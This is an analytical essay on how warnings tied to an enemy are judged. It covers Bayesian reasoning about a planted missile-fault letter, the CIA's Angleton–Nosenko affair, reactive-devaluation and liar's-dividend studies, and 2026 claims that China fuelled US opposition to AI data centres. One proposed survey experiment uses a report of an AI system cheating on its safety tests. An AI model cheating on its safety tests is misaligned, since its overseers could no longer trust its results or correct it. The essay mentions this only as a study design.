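The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. Test results come close to such verifiable information if someone else can repeat the test. Suppose the minister's own laboratory has a test that detects a real fault 95 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If he thinks the letter is honest and puts the chance of a fault at 50 percent, a positive result raises it to 99 percent. If he is certain that the enemy planted the letter and puts the chance at 10 percent, the same result raises it to 91 percent. A negative result lowers it to about 5 percent in the first case and below 1 percent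 in the second. The better the test, the less it matters who wrote the letter, and with a perfect test it would not matter at all.

An enemy can still mislead with true facts by choosing which ones to reveal. It might publish the serial numbers of three missiles that failed and leave out several hundred that passed. The laboratory should therefore test missiles it picks itself. The source also matters if the enemy could have sabotaged the missiles, since the minister would then need better guards rather than a new design. But in both cases the staff learn more by examining the missiles than by studying the engineer's loyalties.

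### Acting before the answer is known

The minister may have to decide before the laboratory reports. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the fault is real. It is then worth taking whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 percent. Proof that the enemy planted the letter would reduce the minister's belief from 50 percent to 10, but the expected loss would still be 10, twice the cost of the precaution. The proof should therefore not change his decision, and he should have taken the precaution even before the letter came.

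The enemy's gain counts as part of the cost of the halt. If the halt costs 5 in money and gives the enemy an advantage worth 15, its full cost is 20. The minister should then order it if he puts the chance of a fault at 50 or 22 percent, but not if he puts it at 10 percent. The enemy's gain raises the chance of a fault needed to justify the halt, but it doesn't change how likely a fault is.

This result depends on the 10 percent starting probability, which has to come from something other than the letter, such as the record of earlier missiles. Most dangers an enemy could invent deserve a far lower figure. If the starting probability is 1 in 1,000, even an honest warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to only 0.9 percent. The expected loss is then 0.9, which is too small to justify a precaution costing 5. A government can therefore take planted warnings seriously when the danger was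 already plausible, without responding to every alarm an enemy invents.

### Angleton and Nosenko

Calculations like these help only if the person making them allows some evidence to count against deception. Suspicion of an enemy plot can easily become unfalsifiable, meaning that its supporters would accept nothing as evidence against it, because they expect a clever enemy to fake evidence of innocence. The Central Intelligence Agency held such a suspicion for much of the 1960s.

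James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), a history written for the agency's own journal, shows that he had reasons to fear deception. During the Second World War, he had seen how Britain caught nearly all the German agents on its territory and used many of them to mislead Berlin. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, turned out to be a Soviet agent.

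In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the CIA and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Six months later another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, offered information to the CIA in Geneva, and he defected in early 1964. Nosenko reassured the Americans that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy in November 1963. He also said that the KGB had caught an important CIA spy, Pyotr Popov, by watching the mail, which meant that it could have caught him without help from a traitor inside the CIA. Moscow would have wanted the Americans to believe both claims whether or not they were true.

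The CIA locked Nosenko up and interrogated him for more than three years. In *Nosenko*, Heuer (1987), a CIA officer who reviewed the files, describes how Nosenko's accusers interpreted almost everything as evidence against him. Nosenko knew about some of the same cases as Golitsyn, so they concluded that the KGB had sent him to divert the investigation. He did not know about other cases that he should have known about, so they concluded that he had not held the jobs he claimed. When he admitted to lying about his rank and his past, they took the admissions as further proof.

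Heuer objected that much of this evidence fitted a genuine defector about as well as a false one, so its likelihood ratio was close to one and it had little value. For example, Nosenko had given three different dates for joining the KGB, but a KGB plant would surely have memorised such a basic part of his story. Nosenko was in fact hiding that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late.

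Royden explains that the accusers also dismissed any Soviet source who vouched for Nosenko as another plant, which left Golitsyn as the only KGB defector they believed. By Heuer's account, they eventually suspected about a dozen sources of being part of the plot. Angleton came to doubt even Oleg Penkovsky, who had supplied valuable information during the Cuban missile crisis and whom the Soviet Union executed in 1963. He also accepted Golitsyn's theory that the hostility between the Soviet Union and China was a pretence.

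CIA veterans said operations against the Soviet Union came to a standstill, and the hunt for traitors ruined the careers of several innocent officers. The CIA's own study of the affair cites a 1968 inspector general's report that strongly criticized the Soviet division's performance. This damage greatly benefited the KGB. If benefit to the enemy were proof of guilt, the people hunting for traitors would have been among the best suspects, and Heuer records that some colleagues did come to suspect the head of the counterintelligence staff, the post Angleton held.

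Other CIA officers eventually looked for evidence that would distinguish a real defector from a false one. Bruce Solie of the Office of Security questioned Nosenko for nine months without hostility and concluded in October 1968 that he was genuine. Nosenko had given the Americans information on some 2,000 KGB officers, which was a great deal for the KGB to sacrifice. In three of the most important cases that he and Golitsyn had both reported, Western services used Nosenko's more detailed information to shut down the Soviet operations. Golitsyn had predicted that the KGB would send someone to undermine him, but Nosenko's information had strengthened Golitsyn's reports. Later KGB defectors knew of no such plot. Angleton still insisted in January 1969 that Nosenko was a provocation, because accepting him would mean rejecting Golitsyn.

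A few people still share Angleton's doubts. Tennent Bagley, one of the CIA officers who first met Nosenko in Geneva, argued in a 2007 book that he was a plant. The Washington Times (2007) praised the book's history of Soviet deception but recommended Heuer's article as one of the best rebuttals. John Schindler, a former counterintelligence official at the National Security Agency, told The Washington Times (2023) that Golitsyn had become a fantasist but that Nosenko had also lied. Heuer accepts that Nosenko lied and attributes the lies to vanity and embarrassment.

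The CIA may then have become too reluctant to suspect anyone. An editor's introduction to Heuer's article suggests that clearing Nosenko helped make the agency unwilling for years to investigate Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. One of the agents Ames betrayed was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general. Angleton had always believed Polyakov was working for the KGB, but the Soviet Union executed him.

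## Do people judge a message differently when it is tied to an enemy?

People tend to rate a proposal lower when they think an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. This happens even among people without the background of James Angleton, who had spent years studying Soviet deception before he began to see it almost everywhere. Psychologists have studied the effect mostly with peace and disarmament plans. Political scientists have separately tested what an accuser gains by calling a true report fake or by attacking the people behind a protest.

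### One plan, three authors

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross asked American pedestrians about a plan by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Everyone judged the same plan, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed it. When they named President Reagan, 90 percent of people thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly. The share was 80 percent when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they named Gorbachev.

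The proposal's rating was 80 percent when it was attributed to the analysts, 10 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan, and 36 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Most of the gap between the two leaders therefore seems to come from distrust of Gorbachev rather than trust in Reagan, although a rating of 80 percent had little room to rise. The study remained an unpublished manuscript, and many readers know it from a later book chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995).

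The pedestrians judged whom the plan would help, so the study doesn't show that attributing a factual statement, such as a count of Soviet missiles, to Gorbachev would have made them disbelieve it.

The other side can also be a domestic institution. Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its South African investments in protest at apartheid rated a divestment plan lower after the university announced it than when it was only a possibility. Some apparent distrust of an enemy may therefore be disappointment with whatever is actually offered.

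### Israeli and Palestinian proposals

Later researchers mostly tested the idea in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict instead of repeating the American survey. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) presented real peace plans but varied which side was said to have written them. In one study, Israeli Jews thought less of a plan their own government had written when they believed it came from the Palestinians. In another, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel judged a Palestinian plan, and each group rated it lower when it supposedly came from the other side.

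When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish "hawks" saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks apparently distrusted even their own government when it wanted compromise, much as Oppenheimer's critics distrusted an American adviser who wanted restraint.

*Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses* (Kahn, Liberman and colleagues, 2016) examined how such distrust spreads to people on one's own side. Jewish-Israeli students who felt more hatred and anger, and less compassion and guilt, generally responded more negatively to a plan for ending the conflict and to smaller cooperative projects. They also saw the plans' supporters as less wise and less patriotic. Most of these links held after the researchers accounted for the students' politics, but the study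 measured the feelings without changing them, so it cannot show that hatred caused the suspicion.

### A study that found no penalty

An enemy's approval did not have the same effect in a telephone survey of 450 Israelis in spring 2006. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, asked about the Geneva Accords, a two-state plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated in 2003. They asked each person to imagine that recent polls showed majority support or majority opposition among Israelis and among Palestinians, or that no polling data were available. The table shows the share who said they would vote for the plan.

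| | Most Palestinians support it | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support it | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No information on Israelis | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose it | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Overall, 48 percent of respondents would vote for the plan when most Palestinians supported it and 52 percent when most Palestinians opposed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Palestinian support also made no difference to whether respondents thought the plan was good for Israel. The views of other Israelis mattered more. When most Israelis backed the plan, 57 percent would vote for it, compared with 39 percent when most opposed it.

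Malhotra and Ginges suggest that people want an agreement both sides will carry out, and therefore prefer one that both sides like or dislike about equally. Support averaged 55 percent when the two publics' views matched and 46 percent when they did not, but that gap could be due to chance. The bottom row of the table fits their explanation. When most Israelis opposed the plan, Palestinian opposition made it more popular, but Palestinian support did not make it less popular than it was with no information about Palestinian views.

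This result doesn't refute the earlier studies. The researchers varied who was said to support the plan, whereas Stillinger's group had varied who was said to have written it. Palestinian approval is therefore closer to a claim that an enemy is amplifying a warning than to a claim that the enemy originated it, and people may care less about whether an enemy likes a message than about whether the enemy wrote it. The imaginary polls also had little influence on what participants believed. When asked on a seven-point scale whether most Palestinians supported the accords, participants told of a supportive majority averaged 3.5, and those told of an opposed majority averaged 3.0. With about 140 people in each group, the survey could also easily have missed a real penalty of 10 percentage points.

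By contrast, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* found in an experiment that Jewish Israelis' opinion of a concession their own side had offered depended on whether a news report described the opponent as accepting or rejecting it.

### Bias or inference?

Malhotra and Ginges quote the American congressman Floyd Spence, who said of arms treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s that the Russians would sign only what suited them, and that "if it is in their best interests, it cannot be in our best interest." Negotiation researchers call this a fixed-pie belief, because it assumes that whatever one side gains the other must lose. The belief is wrong whenever both sides could gain, as they would from a treaty that made accidental war less likely.

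Spence's first step was sound, since governments seldom propose anything they expect will harm them. A pedestrian who knows little about missiles can also reasonably assume that American experts have checked a plan attributed to Reagan for traps, but not one attributed to Gorbachev. How far such an inference is justified depends on what the enemy knows and wants, as with enemy broadcasts about the missile. The 1986 percentages alone do not distinguish pedestrians who reasoned this way from those who simply disliked anything Soviet.

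Vague wording makes it harder to separate bias from differences in interpretation. If a plan promises "security arrangements", an Israeli reader may expect Israeli patrols to continue if an Israeli wrote it, but to end if a Palestinian did. Readers who are told different things about who wrote the plan are then, in effect, rating different plans. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how far such differences in interpretation explain the lower ratings. According to Malhotra and Ginges, that research indicates that people devalue the other side's offers even when the terms leave little or no room for interpretation. This supports the case for bias, but even clear terms can have consequences that an ordinary reader can't foresee.

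A better test would give people enough information to work out a plan's consequences for themselves. If the author's name then no longer affected their judgment, they had probably been using it as a substitute for knowledge. If people who could do the analysis still rated the enemy's plan lower, bias would be the more likely explanation.

### What an accuser gains

In the studies described so far, the researchers told people who was behind a message. In politics, the accusation usually comes from someone the message embarrasses. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, answered a critical Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing a true story as fake.

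Five online experiments with 15,287 American adults ran between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, the politician then said nothing or gave one of two invented replies. In one reply, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally, which is closer to a charge of enemy manipulation.

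When the story was a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. A shift of about 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to just above the 57th percentile. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician. With either reply, that fell to between 32 and 34 percent.

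The attack on opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations. It raised support even among supporters of the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations.

When people saw the remark on video, the tactic gained the politician no detectable support in three of four comparisons across two experiments. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, realistic videos made or altered with AI, and partisan feeling was probably strong. Schiff and colleagues could not determine which of these mattered, if either did. They also point out that the politician only had to deny the story when it was reported in text, but had to claim that someone had faked the video.

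The replies' effect on what people believed is less clear. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had made the remark. Of those who saw no reply, 44 percent believed he had, compared with 36 percent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent after the attack on opponents. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change. A politician may therefore regain some people's support without convincing them that the story is false, perhaps because they like to see him fight back.

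The accusation may also add little to an ordinary denial. In the remaining experiment, 2,996 people saw the politician apologise, deny the story or dismiss it as misinformation by appealing to uncertainty. Dismissing it as misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and that smaller difference could have been chance. This experiment did not include the attack on opponents, so it doesn't show whether blaming an enemy works better than a plain denial.

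The same team found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate this benefit. One false accusation did not lower people's trust in the media compared with silence, but that trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no accusation saying they trusted the media.

### Charges against protesters and nonprofits

The politicians in those experiments blamed opponents at home, whereas governments facing protests often blame a foreign state. During Chile's mass protests in 2019, President Sebastián Piñera said his country was "at war against a powerful enemy", which many took to mean Venezuela's leader. Days earlier, police had leaked a report that allegedly tied some violent demonstrators to Venezuelan and Cuban agitators. *Muddying the Waters*, a political science article on how such accusations affect public opinion, treats them as a common response to large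 protest movements and argues that they matter because nonviolent movements depend on public support.

Arnon, Edwards and Li (2023), in *Message or Messenger?*, ran a survey experiment in China on environmental protests, a subject close to safety warnings. Labels accusing the protesters of crimes made participants more willing to support repression, and it made little difference whether the government or somebody else applied them. The labels did not accuse protesters of serving a foreign power, so the result shows only that an official smear can work without linking its target to an enemy.

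An accusation can also work through fear. A preprint on the same subject, also based on a survey experiment in China, found that negative labels changed people's willingness to protest but not their opinion of the protesters. People apparently took the label as a sign that the government disapproved. If the same holds in the missile example, the minister could stop other engineers from writing to him without persuading anyone that the first engineer worked for the enemy.

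Russians have become more likely to say they would think worse of someone the government labelled a "foreign agent". In November 2023, 36 percent said this in a representative survey by the Levada Center, an independent polling organisation that has had the label itself since 2016. That was up from 26 percent two years earlier, while 4 percent said they would think better of the person. The share who would think worse was 45 percent among people aged 55 and over and 42 percent among those who trusted television. Most respondents did not say that the label would lower their opinion. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and some may have given the answer they considered safe.

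### Officials, engineers and AI

The participants in these studies were pedestrians, students and members of the public who answered surveys. A defence minister, unlike them, has a laboratory, expert staff and a career to protect. These differences may matter less than they seem to. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars tend to overstate the differences between the two groups. But few of those experiments resembled the choice that faced General Golikov, who knew what had happened to his predecessor.

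The messages also differed from most safety warnings. A peace plan is a proposal, and a politician's offensive remark is an event that either happened or did not. An engineer's warning combines a test result, a forecast and a demand, and people might discount each part by a different amount. Most accusations against video failed, which suggests that evidence people can see for themselves is harder to dismiss, but a test log is written, and few people outside the laboratory can interpret it.

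Surveys about AI can more easily show who wants regulation than how people would react to a claim that safety warnings serve an enemy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, among seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who considered AI a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. If seeing AI as risky leads people to support regulation, opponents of regulation have a reason to discredit the warnings, but that doesn't mean mentioning China would discredit them.

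Researchers could give officials and members of the public the same report of an AI system cheating on its safety tests. Some participants would be told nothing about the report's origins, some that Chinese state media had repeated it, and some that a Chinese agency had paid for it. The researchers would need to ask separately how likely participants thought it was that the system had cheated, and whether its developer should delay its release. If mentioning state media changed only the second answer, participants would be objecting to the delay while still accepting the finding.

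## Is China behind American opposition to AI data centres?

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of servers. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. By 2026 residents in much of the United States were fighting plans for new data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, water use and officials who approved projects with little consultation. Few of these campaigns were about misaligned AI. But investors, a think tank and members of Congress responded with the familiar accusation that a rival state, in this case China, was behind the opposition.

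### How the accusation reached Congress

Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, published the most detailed version of this claim, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, on 18 May 2026. The institute mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. Lyman described three channels of influence, starting with state media. In October 2025, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices. The newspaper *China Daily* did the same in March 2026, and Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four states. Lyman pointed out that China was meanwhile paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres.

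Lyman's second channel was a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American Marxist who made a fortune in software and lives in Shanghai. Singham put about $278 million into six American groups between 2017 and 2023. In January 2026 one of them, the anti-war group CodePink, criticised two of Meta's data centres and linked the fight to a "new Cold War on China".

The third channel was foreign charity. The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, the Oak Foundation in Geneva and other donors had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. Some recipients were among the more than 230 organisations that signed a December 2025 letter demanding a national halt to new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for such a halt 107 days later, and Lyman took the speed as a sign of coordination.

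A second report, dated 29 June, covered local campaigns. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, an online summary of both reports, lists 21 campaigns in 14 states that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party. The institute calculated that some of these campaigns had delayed, shrunk or blocked about $23.6 billion of projects.

Politicians took up the accusation quickly. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of "foreign-sourced dark money", and President Trump said of the opposition that "a big part of it is China". On 4 June, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". His letter, as published by the Office of Senator Cotton, cites Lyman's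 first report in a footnote. A House letter to the Justice Department dated 21 July, published by the Office of Representative Gooden (2026), cites both reports. Singham's groups were already under scrutiny. Jason Smith, who chairs the House committee on taxation, had called one of them, the People's Forum, a likely Chinese-funded propaganda arm in a September 2025 letter. In April 2026, he and John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on competition with China, asked the tax authorities to examine the network.

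Some claims grew stronger as they were repeated. Lyman reported that Delhi police, in a case against an Indian news site in Singham's network, had accused the Chinese government of being the site's "ultimate paymaster". In his conclusion, he wrote that the payments "were judicially identified" as Chinese, although a police chargesheet is not a court's finding. Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the same about the whole network. He also mentioned the $2 billion in a way that could easily lead readers to think it was Chinese money. The blogger Andy Masley points out in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that it came from European donors.

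### Kevin O'Leary's two "cells"

The Canadian investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary made the most specific accusation. He leads the investment in Stratos, a data-centre campus planned for 40,000 acres of northwestern Utah. Hundreds of people protested when county commissioners approved the project in early May 2026. O'Leary then said on Fox News that his team had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive advocacy group, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates. He also said the Alliance's tax filings showed links to Chinese funding.

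An internet address can show roughly where someone is posting from, but not who pays them. Reporters from the public broadcaster NPR checked the Alliance's tax filings and found that its 2024 revenue was around $200,000, about the same as in earlier years, according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Michigan Public's copy of the NPR story. The Alliance's spokeswoman said O'Leary had alleged that it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party.

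On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded either group or any of the three people he had named. Berger's *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* records that Fox News broadcast a correction and apologised. Both groups and two of the three people sued O'Leary for defamation. His lawyer told Fortune (2026) that the lawsuit was a "cash grab" and that he looked forward to using it to examine the groups' funding. A court may therefore see funding records that the public cannot, but O'Leary made his accusation before he had them.

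The protests had already forced him to shrink the project. Fortune (2026) reported that he would cut its area by half, while NPR reported a cut to a quarter of the original size.

### Fake accounts with few readers

Chinese operators did post about data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned. Members of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and fake American accounts posted these on X. The members wrote their instructions in Chinese and hid their location. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. This is good evidence of a link to the Chinese state, but it does not show that leaders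 in Beijing ordered the campaign. Data centres were only part of the group's work, which also included attempts to harass Chinese dissidents.

The operators used genuine news. One set of comic strips drew on a regional newspaper's report about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. It did not rate the data-centre campaign on Ben Nimmo's scale for influence operations, but it put the second group, which posted about tariffs and technology, on the lowest step. Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate over data centres had existed before the operators joined it and that he saw no sign that they had succeeded.

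On 27 August X announced a similar discovery. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, roughly 200 of which were posting about AI and energy. TechSpot noticed that at least two of the images X published had appeared in OpenAI's report, so the two companies may have found the same operation.

X did not disclose how many people saw the posts. Renée DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford, was not surprised. In 2022 Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's American elections, and 84 percent of their posts had received no likes.

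Other foreign posts reached more people but may not be connected to any government. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, that repeatedly warned about data centres. That page and a similar one about Kansas were run from Bangladesh. The security company Alethea found signs that such pages were posting whatever would attract attention, probably for money.

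Alethea also counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of what those outlets published about AI. Richards (2026) examined Alethea's examples in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* and found that nearly all of them repeated or repackaged the work of American journalists and researchers. Russian operators invented two stories, but both were about data centres in Armenia. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest".

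It is therefore true that China amplifies American opposition to AI data centres, as do Russia and Iran. This amplification would explain the opposition only if many Americans had seen the material and changed their minds.

### Dates, polls and ballots

The timing is strong evidence against the claim that China started the opposition. Masley notes that local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by the middle of 2025, when outlets close to Singham began writing about data centres. CGTN's video came that October, and the accounts OpenAI banned were active the following winter. Many popular claims about data centres can also be traced to American sources. Searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, the month Bloomberg published a widely discussed article on the subject.

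The opposition grew fastest while foreign operators were active, but almost nobody saw their posts, so the posts cannot account for the size of the increase. In August 2025 the news outlet Heatmap found registered voters evenly divided over a data centre near their homes. By May 2026, 71 percent were against it and 21 percent in favour, a rise in opposition of more than 20 percentage points, or over 30 million voters. Researchers detected no effect on attitudes even from Russia's much larger operation in 2016.

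Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, while a University of Pennsylvania survey at about the same time put opposition at 49 percent. Question wording probably affects the results, so the change within one series is more informative than any single figure. Opposition in the Pennsylvania series rose to 61 percent by early August. In Gallup's poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed, and socialist groups and left-wing charities are unlikely to explain the Republican opposition.

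In June 2026, about 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The PSL's Los Angeles branch was one of six partners in the coalition that campaigned for the ban, but the size of the majority suggests that opposition reached far beyond the party. The result is better evidence of real opposition than any count of posts, because fake accounts cannot vote, but it does not show where voters' opinions came from.

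Even Lyman accepts in his first report that Americans have legitimate concerns about water use, energy costs and grid capacity. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, has attributed billions of dollars in higher capacity costs to demand from data centres, and households pay part of this in their electricity bills. Masley thinks the fears about water rest largely on confused American reporting.

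Most specialists who track foreign operations reached similar conclusions. An analyst at the social media research company Graphika told WIRED that domestic users were leading the online opposition (*China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*). The technology scholar Samm Sacks described Chinese state media as "riding that wave" (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Linvill said he could not rule out that China was secretly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to, because real people were already angry.

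### Who pays the organisers?

A state that sponsors local organisers may leave no trace on social media, so the fake accounts' lack of an audience does not show whether China is sponsoring opposition to data centres. To find out, investigators have to examine the organisers' funding.

The $2 billion from European donors is weak evidence. It went to hundreds of groups, mostly over about ten years, for causes that included climate, conservation and health. Much of it arrived before the dispute over data centres began, and nobody has shown how much paid for campaigns against them. Alberta's inquiry into foreign-funded campaigns had a similar problem. Masley checked the 231 organisations that signed the December letter and found two with loose ties to Singham's circle. As for the 107 days before the bill, Sanders had already called for a halt in December.

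Singham is a more serious concern. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation found that his groups published material closely aligned with the Chinese government's positions and that he shared a Shanghai office with a Chinese media company. Masley, who rejects most of Lyman's first report, accepts that the network is aligned with the Communist Party and has tried to turn Americans against data centres. But this doesn't prove that China funds the network. Singham's software company reportedly sold for $785 million in 2017, so he may have been able to give away $278 million of his own money. By the time of Lyman's reports, the Justice Department had not charged any of Singham's groups under FARA. Fox News reported in late June that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups, and that investigation may produce better evidence.

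The link from Singham to the PSL is less certain. Some of the party's leaders are also executives of his nonprofits, but the party was founded in 2004, long before he began funding them, and Masley notes that the second report does not show that he funds the party. Lyman responds, in an article for Garry's List, that the party's funding is hidden from public view. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that the money comes from Singham.

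The $23.6 billion figure is the total for five projects. The table uses the institute's own descriptions of what happened, with Masley's account of DeForest and Tucson.

| Project | Value | Outcome | The PSL's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | Village called it "not feasible"; developer withdrew | Supported a residents' group |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | County paused permits, later for two years | Led the campaign |
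| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | City refused 7–0; project moved to land outside the city | Worked with a local coalition |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | City refused 7–0 | Brought residents to city hall |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew its request | Publicised a residents' campaign |

The party clearly led only in Prince George's County, which accounts for about a fifth of the total. More than half comes from DeForest and Franklin Township, where residents' groups led. In DeForest, journalists had also exposed details of the project's secrecy agreements. The Tucson project is going ahead on its new site.

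Lyman's defenders can still reasonably argue that councils respond to people who turn up, so a few trained organisers can turn widespread but passive dislike into a vote without changing anyone's opinion. This seems to have happened in Prince George's County, where the party taught residents to canvass and collected more than 20,000 signatures. To find out how often it happens, researchers would have to compare these disputes with similar ones in which the party took no part, but the institute listed only campaigns that involved the party. It linked ten local moratoriums to those campaigns, but by mid-May it had already counted at least 54 nationwide, so many communities evidently acted without the party's help.

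Lyman makes a more modest claim than some of the politicians who cite him. He told reporters that foreign propaganda was only one factor and that "Americans do have serious concerns that need to be heard", according to Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'*. His second report calls the opposition "real and mostly homegrown". The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* reports that Moolenaar similarly accused Beijing of exploiting an open debate, partly through "more disguised methods". Lyman wants Congress to make advocacy groups disclose their foreign funding, which would help to test his suspicions.

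### Who gains?

The claim that China would benefit is the easiest to support. AI companies need enormous computing power, and if they cannot build data centres in the United States, Chinese competitors have more time to catch up. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called Sanders's bill "idiocy" for this reason. China gains less if a blocked project moves a few miles, as the one in Tucson did, than if it is never built. The benefit to China is a fair argument against a national halt, but it is not evidence that China is behind the opposition, because China would gain just as much if every protester were acting independently.

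The accusers have interests too. O'Leary wanted to build Stratos, and NPR found that many of the wealthy people who promote the theory have invested in AI. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, a company that builds infrastructure for digital assets and AI. Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI business.

OpenAI also depends on data centres, and its report calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. Outsiders have to take some of its conclusions on trust because they cannot inspect the account records behind them. But OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed, which makes its finding more credible, because a company that wanted to discredit its opponents would have had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's success. Masley is a useful critic for a similar reason, since he thinks the opposition to data centres is mistaken but still doubts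 that China caused it.

### Electricity bills and existential risk

Lyman's first report also connected the local disputes to warnings about AI itself. On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue advises China's State Council and chairs a national committee on AI governance. Lyman pointed out that both had often appeared in Chinese state media, and called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign".

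The panel discussed human extinction, unemployment and a possible international treaty, and according to Masley it was not about data centres. The Chinese speakers appeared openly under their own names, so the audience could take their positions into account. Xue had also co-written a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks with leading Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and readers can judge its arguments for themselves. Sanders's bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, which Masley takes to include China. Xue has criticised American limits on chip exports, so the ban would be a strange result of Chinese influence.

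Complaints about household electricity bills are separate from warnings about misalignment, in which AI systems don't do what their makers intend. Either can be correct even if the other is wrong. The fake accounts that OpenAI described posted about electricity prices, tariffs and a supposed leak of ChatGPT users' data, so they are not evidence that China was spreading fear of misaligned AI. But the two groups of critics make overlapping demands, because a halt to new data centres would also slow AI development. A politician who wants to keep building can therefore make the same accusation against both.

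## How did Washington and Beijing each describe the September 2026 call to slow AI down?

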